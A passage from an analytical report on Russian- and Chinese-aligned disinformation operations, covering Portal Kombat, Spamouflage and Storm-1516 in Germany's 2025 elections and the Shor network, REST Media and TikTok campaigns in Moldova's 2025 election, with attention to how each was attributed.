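At the very end of 2024, the network added 26 sections for particular countries and regions, including the Basque Country and Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The EEAS believes the aim was to exploit local identities and existing divisions, but doubts that the sections reach the communities they address. It also suspects the network of trying to influence AI chatbots.

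Portal Kombat also keeps other operations' stories in circulation for longer. VIGINUM found that the network had relayed at least 15 of the 77 Storm-1516 stories, taking them from outside sources such as News Front, a site the US government has linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. VIGINUM thought this was probably opportunistic. Because Portal Kombat copies pro-Russian material automatically, it will pick up Storm-1516's fakes without anyone arranging it.

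The EEAS calls the network Russia-aligned but does not say who operates it. Elsewhere it lists the company Tigerweb, along with Social Design Agency and Dougan, among those under EU sanctions for information manipulation. It says several people and companies on the list have direct links to the operations it describes, but it does not connect Tigerweb to any particular operation.

### Spamouflage

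Spamouflage consists of large numbers of new, repurposed or hijacked accounts, mainly on X. They work in clusters, each with its own habits and tasks, such as reacting to breaking news, praising Chinese policy or attacking dissidents. Procedures vary, but the EEAS describes one common pattern in which three clusters target a critic of the Chinese government.

Accounts in one cluster pose as a dissident and publish a video or image that falsely accuses someone else. A second cluster posts this material in replies to government bodies and other relevant organisations. A third cluster then replies to similar organisations with a screenshot of the original post and demands action against the dissident. In one case, an AI-altered video made a dissident appear to accuse the Spanish government and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, of corruption. The method can harm the dissident without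 persuading the public of anything, because it only has to make officials suspicious or frighten the dissident into silence.

The EEAS describes the operation as China-aligned and names no agency or company behind it. The choice of victims and the messages make a Chinese interest obvious, but they do not show whether officials run the accounts themselves or pay a contractor.

### A bot network with two customers

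In 2025 the EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that was boosting posts from both Overload and Spamouflage. This was unusual because Overload otherwise relies almost entirely on its own amplifiers, and Spamouflage accounts mostly interact with one another. Hardly anyone else was sharing either operation's posts, so the same outside accounts are unlikely to have found both by chance.

The EEAS concludes that the accounts' operators were probably given a list of posts to work from, and that different clients can hire the same network. It also found that Russian and Chinese outlets mostly share each other's material opportunistically. Cooperation between Moscow and Beijing could also explain the overlap, but a commercial supplier would explain it without any agreement between the two governments.

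Such suppliers do exist. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and dismantled a service behind 49 million fake accounts, although the EEAS does not link that service to either operation. The EEAS has published no invoice, contract or company name for the network on X, so paid amplification there is an inference from the accounts' behaviour. By contrast, two people paid by Storm-1516 have admitted it.

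If the inference is right, it weakens a common method of attribution. Analysts often treat accounts that repeatedly promote the same content as part of one operation. If they applied that method mechanically to this network, they would merge a Russia-aligned operation with a China-aligned one. Shared amplifiers may mean only that the operations use the same supplier, so analysts need to rely more on evidence about who made the content and who paid for it.

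## What was aimed at Germany?

The federal election of 23 February 2025 was the main event behind Germany's 71 incidents. It was held early because Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition had collapsed on 6 November 2024. The conservatives under Friedrich Merz won, and the AfD came second with its best result up to then. Most of the known false stories attacked the Greens or Merz's party, the CDU, and several presented the AfD as the victim of a plot.

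According to the EEAS, Russian operations against elections go through three phases. Months before the vote, operators try to discredit leading politicians, typically with stories about corruption, repression or ill health. During the campaign, they exploit existing national disputes and also attack state institutions. In the final weeks, they attack the vote itself to make people distrust the result or stay at home. The EEAS considers this sequence predictable enough for governments to prepare for it.

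The best-documented German cases come from Storm-1516. Germany's foreign intelligence service (BND) and its domestic one (BfV) jointly examined ten items that the operation published between July 2024 and July 2025. Clasmann and Meyer (2025), in *Berlin Accuses Russia of Cyberattack, Election Meddling*, gave dates for eight of them:

| Date | False story | Distance from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2024 | Foreign minister Annalena Baerbock had an affair with a gigolo in Africa | 209 days before |
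| 5 December 2024 | Economy minister Robert Habeck committed sexual abuse | 80 days before |
| 30 January 2025 | Habeck sold stolen artworks | 24 days before |
| 3 February 2025 | Merz was mentally unstable and had been in a psychiatric institution | 20 days before |
| 17 February 2025 | Leipzig's postal ballots left out the AfD | 6 days before |
| 6 May 2025 | The new government had a programme to promote immigration | 72 days after |
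| 27 May 2025 | Merz profited from an alleged delivery of Taurus missiles | 93 days after |
| 4 July 2025 | Merz killed polar bear cubs on a hunting trip to Canada | 131 days after |

The list fits the three phases only loosely. The ballot story was the last one before the vote, as the pattern predicts. But the stories about Habeck's art dealing and Merz's mental health appeared in the final month, long after the first phase should have ended. The operators kept attacking the candidates while they took up new targets. The Baerbock video came out more than three months before the coalition collapsed, so its makers can't have had a February election in mind.

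### False scandals about the candidates

In the best-known video of the campaign, a supposed schoolgirl says Habeck, the Greens' lead candidate, assaulted her. heise online's *Taming the Problem Bear* identifies the video as an AI fake and reports that the authorities noticed it shortly after it appeared on X. They issued no specific public warning at first. Most such fakes attract almost no attention, and officials fear that denouncing something posted by ten troll accounts would give it a far larger audience.

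The accusation against Habeck still found an audience. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari (2025) tracked the campaign in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, written for CeMAS, a German research centre on disinformation and extremism, and the non-profit Alliance4Europe. An article containing the accusation was the Storm-1516 link that Telegram users shared most often. It accounted for 228 of the 692 posts they found there, or one in three.

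The Foundation to Battle Injustice also published a video accusing Merz and Ursula von der Leyen of abuse. Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation in 2021, and it presents itself as a human rights group. Smirnova and her co-authors treat its campaign as separate from Storm-1516 but closely connected, because some of the same German-speaking influencers shared material from both soon after it appeared. These influencers included real people, such as the pro-Russian activists Alena Dirksen and Jovica Jovic, and pseudonymous accounts, such as "Wika la Loca". The researchers saw no sign that the pseudonymous accounts were automated. They could not tell from open sources whether anyone had paid the influencers, as Storm-1516 had paid some American influencers.

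The operators also targeted less prominent politicians, including Marcus Faber, who chaired the parliamentary defence committee. According to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, a claim that Faber was a Russian agent came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation. The German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV traced the claim, which used public fear of Russian influence to discredit him.

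The EEAS notes that such attacks often ran alongside favourable coverage of other politicians. In Germany this was easiest to see in openly Russian media. RT DE, the German service of the state broadcaster RT, favoured the AfD's Alice Weidel and published flattering facts and excerpts from her speeches, according to Länder-Analysen (2025). Its website and twelve mirror sites received four million visits in January 2025, roughly as many as the *Ostsee-Zeitung*, a regional newspaper.

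### A network of news sites in reserve

The operators began registering German domains for fake news sites within two weeks of the coalition's collapse. The Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian influence operations, worked with CORRECTIV and NewsGuard to uncover at least 95 of these sites. In *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network*, the group reported that 94 of them had not yet been used in any known campaign. The other, presseneu.de, had already carried a false story.

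The other sites held the operation's usual AI-rewritten news, largely the same material reworded for each site. The domain names followed a pattern similar to that of a network built for the 2024 American presidential election. Because the investigators exposed the sites while nearly all were still unused, journalists could recognise the addresses when a new scandal appeared on one.

### Immigration, war and crime

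In the second phase, according to the EEAS, the operators concentrated on immigration and also blamed the government for economic and energy problems. One Storm-1516 story claimed that Germany had agreed to take in 1.9 million workers from Kenya. Germany had signed a migration agreement with Kenya in September 2024, but the number was invented. Another story used a real missing-person case and claimed that a Muslim had murdered the person. CORRECTIV also found a story that the German army planned to mobilise 500,000 men for an operation in Eastern Europe, which presented support for Ukraine as a threat to voters' families.

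The Foundation to Battle Injustice contributed an article that falsely claimed the Greens and Ukraine had recruited migrants and young Germans to commit crimes so that the AfD would be blamed. Anyone who believed it could dismiss real evidence against AfD supporters as part of the plot.

Stephan Protschka, an AfD member of the Bundestag, shared this claim on Facebook, X and Telegram. By 9 February, Facebook users, including three AfD district associations, had shared his post 230 times. The post had about 5,400 views on X and 498 on Telegram. The AfD group in the district assembly of Hamburg-Mitte posted another of the foundation's videos, about the cost of aid to Ukraine, which got 391 views. These audiences were small, but a member of parliament gave the claim a credibility that an anonymous account could not. The findings include no evidence that Protschka knew where the claim came from.

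The EEAS reports that other fake accounts, belonging to Russian networks, widely shared AI-generated images of an apocalyptic Germany overrun by chaos and crime during the campaign, to discredit one party and promote its opponents. The EEAS does not name the party or the operation. It also gives no figures for how widely the images were shared, so their reach cannot be compared with that of the false scandals.

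The images were also harder to fact-check than the fabricated scandals. Fact-checkers can establish that Habeck did not sell stolen paintings, but a picture of a burning, lawless city is more a prediction than a claim about a past event. Proving that AI made the picture does little to ease the fear it appeals to, and some viewers would have recognised it as artificial from the start.

### How far the stories travelled

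Smirnova and colleagues measured the spread on three platforms:

| Platform | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | Links to Germany-related Storm-1516 sites, 1 July 2024 to 11 February 2025 | 3,280 posts |
| Telegram | The same kind of links, 4 July 2024 to 23 January 2025 | 692 posts in 395 channels and groups, with 4.7 million views |
| TikTok | Four videos by one account, with material from Storm-1516 and the foundation | 3.9 million views |

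The Telegram figure counts message views, which averaged about 6,800 per message. It does not show how many people opened the links, and someone who followed several of these channels could have been counted several times. Many of the channels were right-wing extremist or devoted to conspiracy theories, so much of this audience was probably already hostile to the Greens and the CDU.

TikTok view counts are the main evidence that the stories reached a wider public. All four videos came from an account called "Jens Menke", and the most successful had 1.7 million views. But the account had mostly posted screen recordings of RT DE articles, which few people watched, and the researchers suspected that somebody had artificially boosted the later videos. Their conclusion that the campaigns reached people outside the usual audience for disinformation therefore depends on views that may not all be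 genuine.

All the counts also end before the last twelve days of the campaign. They leave out the ballot videos, which were the most direct attack on the election.

Doppelgänger is an operation that clones real news sites. Bavarian intelligence found that 30% of the clicks on the operation's material came from Germany, according to EUalive's *Germany is exposed to sharper Russian disinformation* (2026).

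### Ballots and attack warnings

The attack on the vote itself relied mainly on claims that officials in Leipzig had left the AfD off the ballot paper and that somebody in Hamburg had destroyed votes for the party before the count. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked both claims, according to *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (Khera, 2025). The investigative outlet VSquare (2025) describes a two-minute video on X that purported to show AfD ballots being destroyed a few days before the election. German security services attributed the video to Storm-1516.

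Such videos can be made without AI, by printing imitation ballots and filming a pair of hands shredding them. Brandenburg's interior ministry describes the operation's election videos as "manipulated or staged". These two claims would have been easier to stage than the accusation against Habeck, which needed a convincing witness.

The story was useful whatever the result because it presented the AfD as the victim. If the party did badly, its supporters had an explanation, and if it did well, they could believe it had done even better. The effect on turnout is harder to guess. Someone who feared for their postal vote might have decided not to vote, or might have voted in person to make sure their vote counted.

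This time the authorities spoke out two days before the vote. On 21 February, the government announced that its security agencies had identified fake videos about ballot manipulation as part of a Russian campaign, according to Connor (2025), in *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*. The usual argument for silence was weaker here because the videos could mislead people about whether their votes would count, and a correction after the election would have been too late.

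The EEAS also found content in Germany and Poland that amplified warnings of security threats and alleged terrorist attacks on election day. It does not say which operation was behind the German warnings, how the operators made them or how many people saw them. The fear had a real basis, since a driver had rammed a crowd in Munich on 13 February and killed two people. A false warning needs less proof to work than a false scandal, because a cautious person may stay at home without fully believing it.

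### What the German government said in December

On 12 December 2025 the Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev, and publicly blamed Russia for Storm-1516 and for an August 2024 cyberattack on the company that runs German air traffic control.

Press accounts differ on what the ministry said about the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Khera, reporting for AFP, opens by saying there was proof that GRU-run hacker groups were responsible for both the cyberattack and the influence operations. Connor, reporting for Deutsche Welle, links the GRU only to the cyberattack and attributes Storm-1516 to Russia.

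The ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, had used different terms for the two cases. Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign* quotes him in translation as saying that the GRU "is responsible" for the cyberattack. He said that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence and destabilise Germany's internal affairs, including the election. He also said there was reliable information that two Moscow organisations, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the "Two-Headed Eagle Movement", were behind the campaign and that the GRU supported them. Clasmann and Meyer's account for the German agency dpa likewise refers to "organisations backed by the GRU".

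The ministry therefore accused the GRU of supporting the people behind Storm-1516, but did not say that GRU officers ran the operation. In its post on X that day, reproduced in Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), the ministry blamed Russia for the "coordinated information manipulation" and did not mention the GRU.

Even so, this went further than VIGINUM, which could not confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise was directly involved. In *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, outside researchers at the Gnida Project say they were "really sceptical" about the think tank's involvement until the *Washington Post* reported on the leaked payment documents.

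The German government said it had "absolutely solid proof" but would not describe it, because doing so would expose the work of its intelligence services. Outsiders can check that the videos were fake and that known Storm-1516 sites carried the stories, but they have to rely on the government's word for the GRU's role. The Russian embassy called all the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd" but did not say who else might have made the videos.

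The timing of the attribution drew some criticism. heise online pointed out that it came half a year after VIGINUM's report and that the interior ministry could not explain the delay. It also came days before talks in Berlin on a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, and while the government was planning wider powers for its intelligence services. These circumstances may help explain the timing, but they are not evidence against the finding. Officials told heise online that attribution had become easier, partly because Russian operators felt safer and covered their tracks less carefully.

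Germany announced that it would support new EU sanctions against individuals, restrict Russian diplomatic staff and, with its EU partners, monitor Russian diplomats' travel within the Schengen area from January 2026. Its attribution was a national decision that did not commit the EU, and three months later the EEAS still listed Storm-1516 as "non-attributed".

### Merz after the election

The attacks on Merz continued after he won. On 6 May 2025, the day parliament elected him chancellor, a fake official website announced a fabricated government programme to encourage immigration. The story reused the main theme of the election campaign to suggest that conservative voters had been cheated.

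Three weeks later, a video accused Merz of making money from an alleged delivery of Taurus cruise missiles. He had argued for supplying these missiles to Ukraine, so the story gave a corrupt motive to a position he really held. The July video about the polar bear cubs had nothing to do with policy and made him look cruel. These stories fit the German government's charge that the campaign was also a continuing effort to destabilise the country's politics, since there was no upcoming federal election that they could have been meant to influence.

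### The state elections of 2026

In December 2025 the head of the BfV, Sinan Selen, warned that Russia could step up sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation around the 2026 regional elections, according to Arab News' *German spy chief warns of Russia threat to 2026 regional polls* (2025). By early August 2026 there were signs of this in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state due to vote on 6 September, n-tv's *Desinformationsversuche vor Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) reported.

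The stories followed the pattern of the previous year. One accused the CDU's candidate for state premier of detaining young refugees. Others claimed that somebody had destroyed postal votes for the AfD. Faktenfackel's *Gefälschtes Video zu Briefwahlbetrug in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), which summarises a check by CORRECTIV, reports that two videos making this claim together drew more than 100,000 views on X and YouTube. EUalive reports that investigators later linked the ballot campaign to Storm-1516. It also says that the disinformation targeted the centrist parties and spared the AfD, which achieved its best result ever, and its possible coalition partner, the BSW.

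Election observers noted targeted disinformation but no significant incidents on polling day, according to the dpa-AFX report *Beobachter* (2026). The observers therefore did not find the fraud described in the videos.

Some fakes about the election may not have been foreign. In late August, Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) described a YouTube video, one of many like it, in which a deepfake newsreader warned that the established parties might rig the postal vote against the AfD. The message alone does not show who made such a video, because domestic activists and people who only want advertising money can make one as easily as a Russian contractor can.

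Ballot videos appeared again before Berlin's state election on 20 September. Three days before the vote, an English-language X account called "Ellie" posted a video of a man who appeared to open postal votes and cut up those for the AfD. Faktenfackel rated the video false and classified it as Storm-1516. The use of English suggests that the video was not intended only for Berlin's voters, and it could also lead people abroad to believe that German elections are rigged.

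Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, produces fake news videos. According to *Matrjoschka* (Wannenmacher, 2026), its clips carried the logos of *Tagesschau*, ZDF and *Der Spiegel* and made serious accusations against candidates, now including those in state and local elections. Unlike a national politician, a candidate for a town council may have no press office to deny such a story and no reporters ready to check it.

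The federal government's capacity to respond had grown little. Its unit for detecting foreign information manipulation began work in June 2024, but in December 2025 the interior ministry still described it as "under construction". In October 2026, EUalive reported that the group doing the daily monitoring had about 10 to 20 people and no powers to investigate or impose penalties.

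## What was aimed at Moldova?

Moldova has about 2.4 million people but was a target in 94 of the 540 incidents. That is one incident for every 26,000 inhabitants, compared with one for every 640,000 in France. Much of the activity concerned the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, in which President Maia Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) was defending its majority. The unusually close monitoring of that election probably also raised the count.

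People widely regarded the vote as decisive for Moldova's path into the EU, according to ODIHR (2026), the human rights office through which the OSCE observes elections. The OSCE is a security organisation to which both Russia and the Western states belong. Moldova had been an EU candidate since 2022. PAS had won 63 of the 101 seats in 2021, and Newsday reported before the vote that the ballot included several parties friendly to Russia but no viable pro-European alternative to PAS. In such a small electorate, a few tens of thousands of votes could decide whether the country changed course.

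### From April to September

Operation Overload turned to Moldova first. The EEAS found that it prioritised the country from April, when the speaker of parliament announced the election date. NewsGuard counted 39 false stories about Moldova from the operation between mid-April and mid-July, compared with none in the previous year. The stories imitated 23 outlets, including the BBC, *The Economist* and *Vogue*, and drew nearly two million views on Telegram.

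Storm-1516 concentrated on Armenia from April, then moved to Moldova as the vote approached. Its activity there peaked in September. After the election, both operations turned mainly to Armenia, which was due to vote in June 2026. The operators had no obvious reason to stop targeting Sandu, who was still president, so they seem to have chosen their targets according to election dates.

The attacks broadly followed the three phases seen in Germany. They began with Sandu and her prime minister, Dorin Recean, moved on to censorship, strikes and energy prices, and ended with the vote. In the last phase, Storm-1516 used polling-station footage that its operators had produced offline. The EEAS does not describe what the footage showed or where the operators filmed it.

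### The stories about Maia Sandu

The EEAS groups the accusations against Sandu into moral depravity, corruption, obedience to the West and loss of sovereignty. Overload's videos claimed that she had embezzled $24 million and was addicted to psychotropic drugs. Other stories baselessly accused her party of exploiting minors. She was also accused of taking orders from the EU and NATO and preparing to surrender Moldova's independence to Romania.

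A journalist at an American celebrity-gossip site discovered that somebody had cloned the site and put her name on an invented article, according to *Battling Russia's bots* (2025). The article, which appeared on 1 August, claimed that Sandu had spent $400,000 on "illegally obtained sperm" from gay celebrities, including Elton John. Few people visited the cloned site; networked social media accounts spread the article instead. The story combined an accusation of corruption with the charge that Sandu violated traditional values, a regular theme of the campaign.

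*Battling Russia's bots* calls this a "matryoshka" operation, after the Russian nesting doll. Overload is also known as Matryoshka, but Storm-1516 imitates real websites too, so the label is not enough to identify who was responsible.

The claim that war was coming came openly from the Russian state. In September its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, falsely alleged that the EU was going to "occupy Moldova" and that NATO planned to threaten Transnistria, the breakaway region in the east, from Odesa. It added that falsified election results would bring Moldovans onto the streets. Russian officials and the state news agency TASS then repeated the claims.

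False stories inside Moldova spread a similar fear by linking the twice-yearly call-up for national service to the war in Ukraine. Igor Dodon, a former president and opposition leader, accused the government of preparing the country for war. His accusation was close to the Russian message, but he made it openly as a Moldovan politician, so it was ordinary campaigning. Voters could hear much the same warning from a foreign intelligence service, anonymous accounts and a politician they knew.

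### The Shor network

The most distinctive part of the campaign against Moldova was a network of locals paid to work for Ilan Shor, a businessman and politician who fled to Moscow. In April 2023 a court sentenced Shor in absentia to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering. Two months later the Constitutional Court declared his party unconstitutional.

The network bought votes during the presidential election and EU referendum of 2024. According to the European Press Prize, two undercover reporters received accounts at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank, through which the network would pay them. One received 30,000 roubles in two instalments. The network told them to vote against European integration and for the presidential candidate it had chosen.

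UNN's *Russian fake news network wants to influence elections in Moldova* quotes the Moldovan police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, as saying that Shor's campaigns had mainly been about money in 2024 but focused on disinformation in 2025. Vote-buying continued, though. ODIHR considered the evidence of extensive vote-buying schemes credible, and police said they had identified more than 138,000 accounts and transactions connected with them since the 2024 votes.

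Reporters from the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă* infiltrated the propaganda operation. According to Radio Moldova's *Moscow-backed disinformation network targets Moldova's elections*, they found hundreds of fake TikTok and Facebook accounts run by activists from the Victory Bloc, an alliance of parties linked to Shor. "Curators" from Russia had trained the activists for months in secret Telegram groups.

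*Paid to post* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the network's hierarchy, in which recruits started as "communication activists" and could be promoted to "InfoLeader". The curators gave them tasks and told them what performance they expected. The network published 12,655 posts between July and September, about 44% of all the posts the researchers collected.

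The BBC also placed a reporter inside the network. *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) reports that the network promised to pay participants for posting pro-Russian propaganda and false stories about PAS. The reporter and 34 other recruits attended secret online seminars, where they learned to write posts, sometimes with ChatGPT, that would look "organic". A coordinator offered up to 3,000 lei (about €150) a month, a little under a fifth of Moldova's average monthly salary.

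The organisers also paid people to run an opinion poll in the name of a non-existent organisation. Participants looked for supporters of the pro-Russian opposition and secretly recorded them. The published result showed PAS losing, and several news sites in other countries repeated it, according to Adnkronos' *Moldova, BBC discovers network offering money in exchange for posts* (2025). The organisers planned to use the poll to challenge the official result, since opposition supporters could cite it as evidence of fraud if PAS won.

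Some of the network's activity was meant to get people to act offline. *Interfering from Exile* (Nazari, Kubś and colleagues, 2025) studied the promotion of demonstrations linked to Shor and found what appeared to be a coordinated group of accounts advertising a Telegram bot on five platforms, including TikTok and the Russian network Odnoklassniki. Days before the vote, police arrested 74 people in 250 raids over an alleged Russian-backed plan to start riots.

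The evidence about how this network worked is unusually direct because reporters attended its training and saw its instructions. But the EEAS's data comes mostly from X, so the 94 incidents may leave out much of what Shor's recruits did on TikTok and Facebook.

### REST Media

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) traced REST Media, which looked like a new investigative news outlet, to Rybar, a Russian military channel on Telegram with about 1.3 million subscribers. The EU has sanctioned one of Rybar's founders, Mikhail Zvinchuk. REST Media's operators registered its domain on 20 June 2025 through services that hide the owner, and opened accounts on X and Telegram four days later.

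The strongest evidence linking REST to Rybar came from image files on the REST website. Several still contained the address of the folder where somebody had saved them, which included both "Rybar" and "REST". The two websites also used the same Russian hosting company. Of the 26,483 Russian sites the researchers found there, only 12 used a particular file-transfer program, all with identical settings. Two of these belonged to Rybar and one was REST, but another was a women's forum, so the shared settings alone would prove little.

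DFRLab also treats the time stamps as a sign of Russian production. Fifty-four images carried the same creation time on 11 April, more than two months before the launch, in the UTC+3 time zone. The early date is good evidence of planning, but the time zone is weaker evidence of location because Moldova and Moscow share it in April. The folder names are convincing evidence of the link to Rybar even without the time zone.

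REST published 19 articles about Moldova, mostly presenting Sandu and PAS as power-hungry and controlled by the West. It probably used AI for its illustrations. DFRLab found instructions sold online for making images in almost the same style with the image generator Midjourney, but it could not establish which tool REST had used.

Few people would have seen the articles without help from other accounts. H.D. Hartmann, whom pro-Kremlin media had quoted as a Romanian analyst, promoted one in a Romanian-language TikTok video, describing Moldova as a colony and Sandu as a servant of Berlin. Other accounts repeatedly reposted the video, which reached more than three million views. REST's material received 2,340 views on Telegram in the same dataset.

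Some of this popularity may have been bought. The material drew 469,000 reactions from 3.11 million views, or about 15 per 100 views. Videos from other networks that researchers monitored on TikTok in September received fewer than two likes and shares per 100 views, though the two measures may not match exactly. The research group Reset Tech separately found clusters of accounts in Africa that it believed somebody had hired to promote REST.

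REST also shared promoters with other Russian operations. Two X accounts that had previously spread CopyCop material got more than 700,000 views with four posts about REST. The Gnida Project, in *Disinformation update*, noticed that Storm-1516's usual influencers sometimes promoted REST more often than Storm-1516's own stories. The project suspects that REST is connected to the GRU, but paid influencers may have several customers, as may the bot network that boosted both Overload and Spamouflage.

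### AI videos and TikTok's removals

The EEAS singles out the Moldovan election for the use of AI videos to impersonate particular people, and says such videos are becoming more convincing. It gives no figure for Moldova. ODIHR mentions a deepfake that falsely announced a 50% cut in gas prices for September. TikTok removed 1,173 accounts that impersonated Moldovan public officials, though an account can impersonate someone with just a copied photograph and no AI.

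Context.ro's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* identified 128 accounts that published almost nothing but AI-generated videos. The European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE, 2025) monitored 93 accounts that specialised in manipulative AI content, nearly all of it against Sandu and PAS. It found a much higher share of AI material than in the Romanian campaigns it had followed. Moldpres' *Promo-LEX warns about networks of fake accounts manipulating votes on TikTok* describes another network, which grew from 25 core accounts to more than 500 and collected 1.3 million views in 72 hours.

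*The infrastructure of an information war* (Voinea, 2025) reports the largest count. Between 1 and 23 September, the networks that researchers were monitoring posted 9,882 TikTok videos, which drew 93.1 million views. That is about 40 views for every person in Moldova, though the total includes repeat views, views from abroad and possibly views from fake accounts.

TikTok's action against these networks is harder to measure than the EEAS's figure of more than 13,000 accounts suggests. In October TikTok's *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025) gave a lower figure for covert networks and a much higher one for fake accounts in general:

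| Source | What it counted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| EEAS | Inauthentic accounts that TikTok disrupted in September | More than 13,000 |
| TikTok | Accounts in five covert networks, August and September | At least 7,593 |
| TikTok | All fake accounts removed, 1 July to 28 September | More than 134,000 |

The first two rows should be close, since both describe networks that attacked the government and promoted the opposition. TikTok may have found more accounts after October, or the EEAS may have included networks that TikTok left out. The third row measures something different, because a fake account may exist only to sell followers or advertise a product.

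According to the EEAS, the networks posted similar comments that AI may have written. In September, TikTok announced that it had found probable commenting-for-hire schemes in Bangladesh. People who copy from a script also produce similar comments, so the similarity does not prove that AI was used.

The TikTok campaign stayed focused on Moldova after the election rather than moving to Armenia. Overload and Storm-1516 could switch countries, but networks built for a Moldovan audience were less useful elsewhere. Moldova's government centre for countering disinformation followed one group of accounts from October to December and counted 5,588 posts and about 50 million views, according to Moldpres' *Networks of inauthentic social media accounts mobilized after elections*. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) then found at least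 25 accounts calling for protests on 25 March 2026, which never took place.

### Who was supposed to see it?

Some of the content supports the EEAS's view that the false stories in Western European languages were also meant for people outside Moldova. EDMO describes dozens of Overload clips that presented Moldova as a danger to other Europeans, claiming that it supplied weapons to organised crime in Germany and would disrupt the EU's economy. Moldovan voters had little reason to care about these claims, but Germans who believed them might oppose Moldova joining the EU.

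However, a story's language does not always show who it is aimed at. Someone can translate an English story for Moldovan readers and present it as a foreign revelation. Many Moldovans also live in Western Europe. The authorities opened 301 polling stations in 41 countries for voters abroad, some of whom may read the news in Italian, French or German.

The EEAS's reliance on X also makes Overload's Western European material easier to see than the rest. Shor's recruits, Hartmann and the AI accounts addressed Moldovans on TikTok and Facebook. The evidence therefore points to two simultaneous campaigns, one that tried to change the vote and another that tried to make Moldova look like a corrupt and dangerous future member of the EU.

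### How Moldova defended the election

The most effective measures targeted electoral corruption. In June, parliament broadened its legal definition and introduced tougher penalties. Between 14 July and 13 October, the authorities carried out 848 searches, detained 122 people and opened 20 criminal cases. Many people told ODIHR's observers that the stricter penalties deterred vote-buying.

The authorities had less success getting online content removed. They sent platforms around 1,000 removal requests during the campaign, and the platforms did not act on most of them. Civil society groups reported more than 12,500 posts, accounts and networks, and the platforms acted on fewer than half. Officials told ODIHR that they had little influence over the companies because the Moldovan market is small. Meta, Alphabet and Telegram did not respond to the observers' requests for meetings.

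Besides the EEAS's monitoring, the EU helped through weekly meetings that the European Commission arranged between the platforms and civil society groups from 1 September. The platforms reacted faster towards the end of the campaign, but the content they removed had often already spread.

Some of the weaknesses were in Moldova's own response. Several agencies reported content to platforms separately, with no common definition of disinformation or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They did not publish their requests or the platforms' reasons for refusing them. Ministries sometimes denied false stories to journalists but rarely used their own websites or social media to correct them. When the call-up story appeared, for instance, the defence ministry's channels gave the public little or no information.

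This secrecy also made it harder to answer opposition politicians, who accused the government of using the campaign against disinformation to label its critics a "threat to peace". A public record of the removal requests would have let outsiders check whether officials were reporting fake accounts or hostile opinions. ODIHR found that some advertisements by civil society groups seemed to target particular opposition parties and may have broken campaign funding rules.

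### The excluded parties

The most serious objections are to keeping parties off the ballot. In August a court restricted the four parties in the Victory Bloc as alleged successors to Shor's banned party, and the election commission refused to register the bloc.

The other two cases came just before the election. On 25 September a court restricted Heart of Moldova, a member of the opposition Patriotic Bloc, and the next day the commission removed its candidates. The commission also cancelled the registration of another party, Moldova Mare, that day over alleged foreign funding and bribery. The Supreme Court rejected Moldova Mare's final appeal on election day, a few hours before the polls closed. Even if the appeal had succeeded, it would have been too late for the party to campaign and for most people to vote for it.

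The government's side had a serious argument for acting before the election, because a later fine cannot take back votes already bought, and a party with secret foreign funding deprives its rivals of a fair contest. The Supreme Court accepted intelligence that Heart of Moldova had received about €1.2 million from Shor's organisation. However, the court required only that the accusation be plausible, because the restriction was provisional. The election commission had earlier said that it could not conclusively confirm serious funding violations by the party. Although the order was provisional, it came two days before the election, so its effect on that election was permanent.

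Timing also mattered in the case of Democracy at Home. After complaints on election day, the commission found that the party had committed violations serious enough to justify exclusion. It withdrew the party's public funding, but the Constitutional Court confirmed the party's seats. ODIHR concluded that the late decisions on Heart of Moldova and Moldova Mare limited those parties' right to an effective remedy and were inconsistent with international standards. It recommended that Moldova impose irreversible penalties only when there is time for an appeal.

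Fazi goes much further in *Moldova*, arguing that the government exploited warnings about Russia to justify a "sweeping crackdown" on the opposition, and that the election was "hardly" free and fair. The late exclusions and the restrictions on voters in Transnistria support part of this criticism. The authorities provided these voters with 12 polling stations and 23,500 ballots, down from 30 stations and 90,000 ballots in 2024, and two of the 12 stations ran out of ballots.

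But the observers disagreed with his overall verdict. They found that the election was competitive and "offered voters a clear choice", with 15 parties, four blocs and four independents originally registered. They also found that foreign interference, illegal money, cyberattacks and disinformation had marred it. On election day, a cyberattack led the authorities to block a hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline, and bomb threats interrupted voting at some polling stations. Jillian Stirk, who led the ODIHR mission, said Moldova had shown "impressive resilience", according to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

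PAS kept its majority. The journalists, activists and officials who spoke to the Committee to Protect Journalists were surprised and relieved by the clear result (*Moldovan media caught between democracy and Russian interference*, 2025).

### Did the same methods appear in Armenia?

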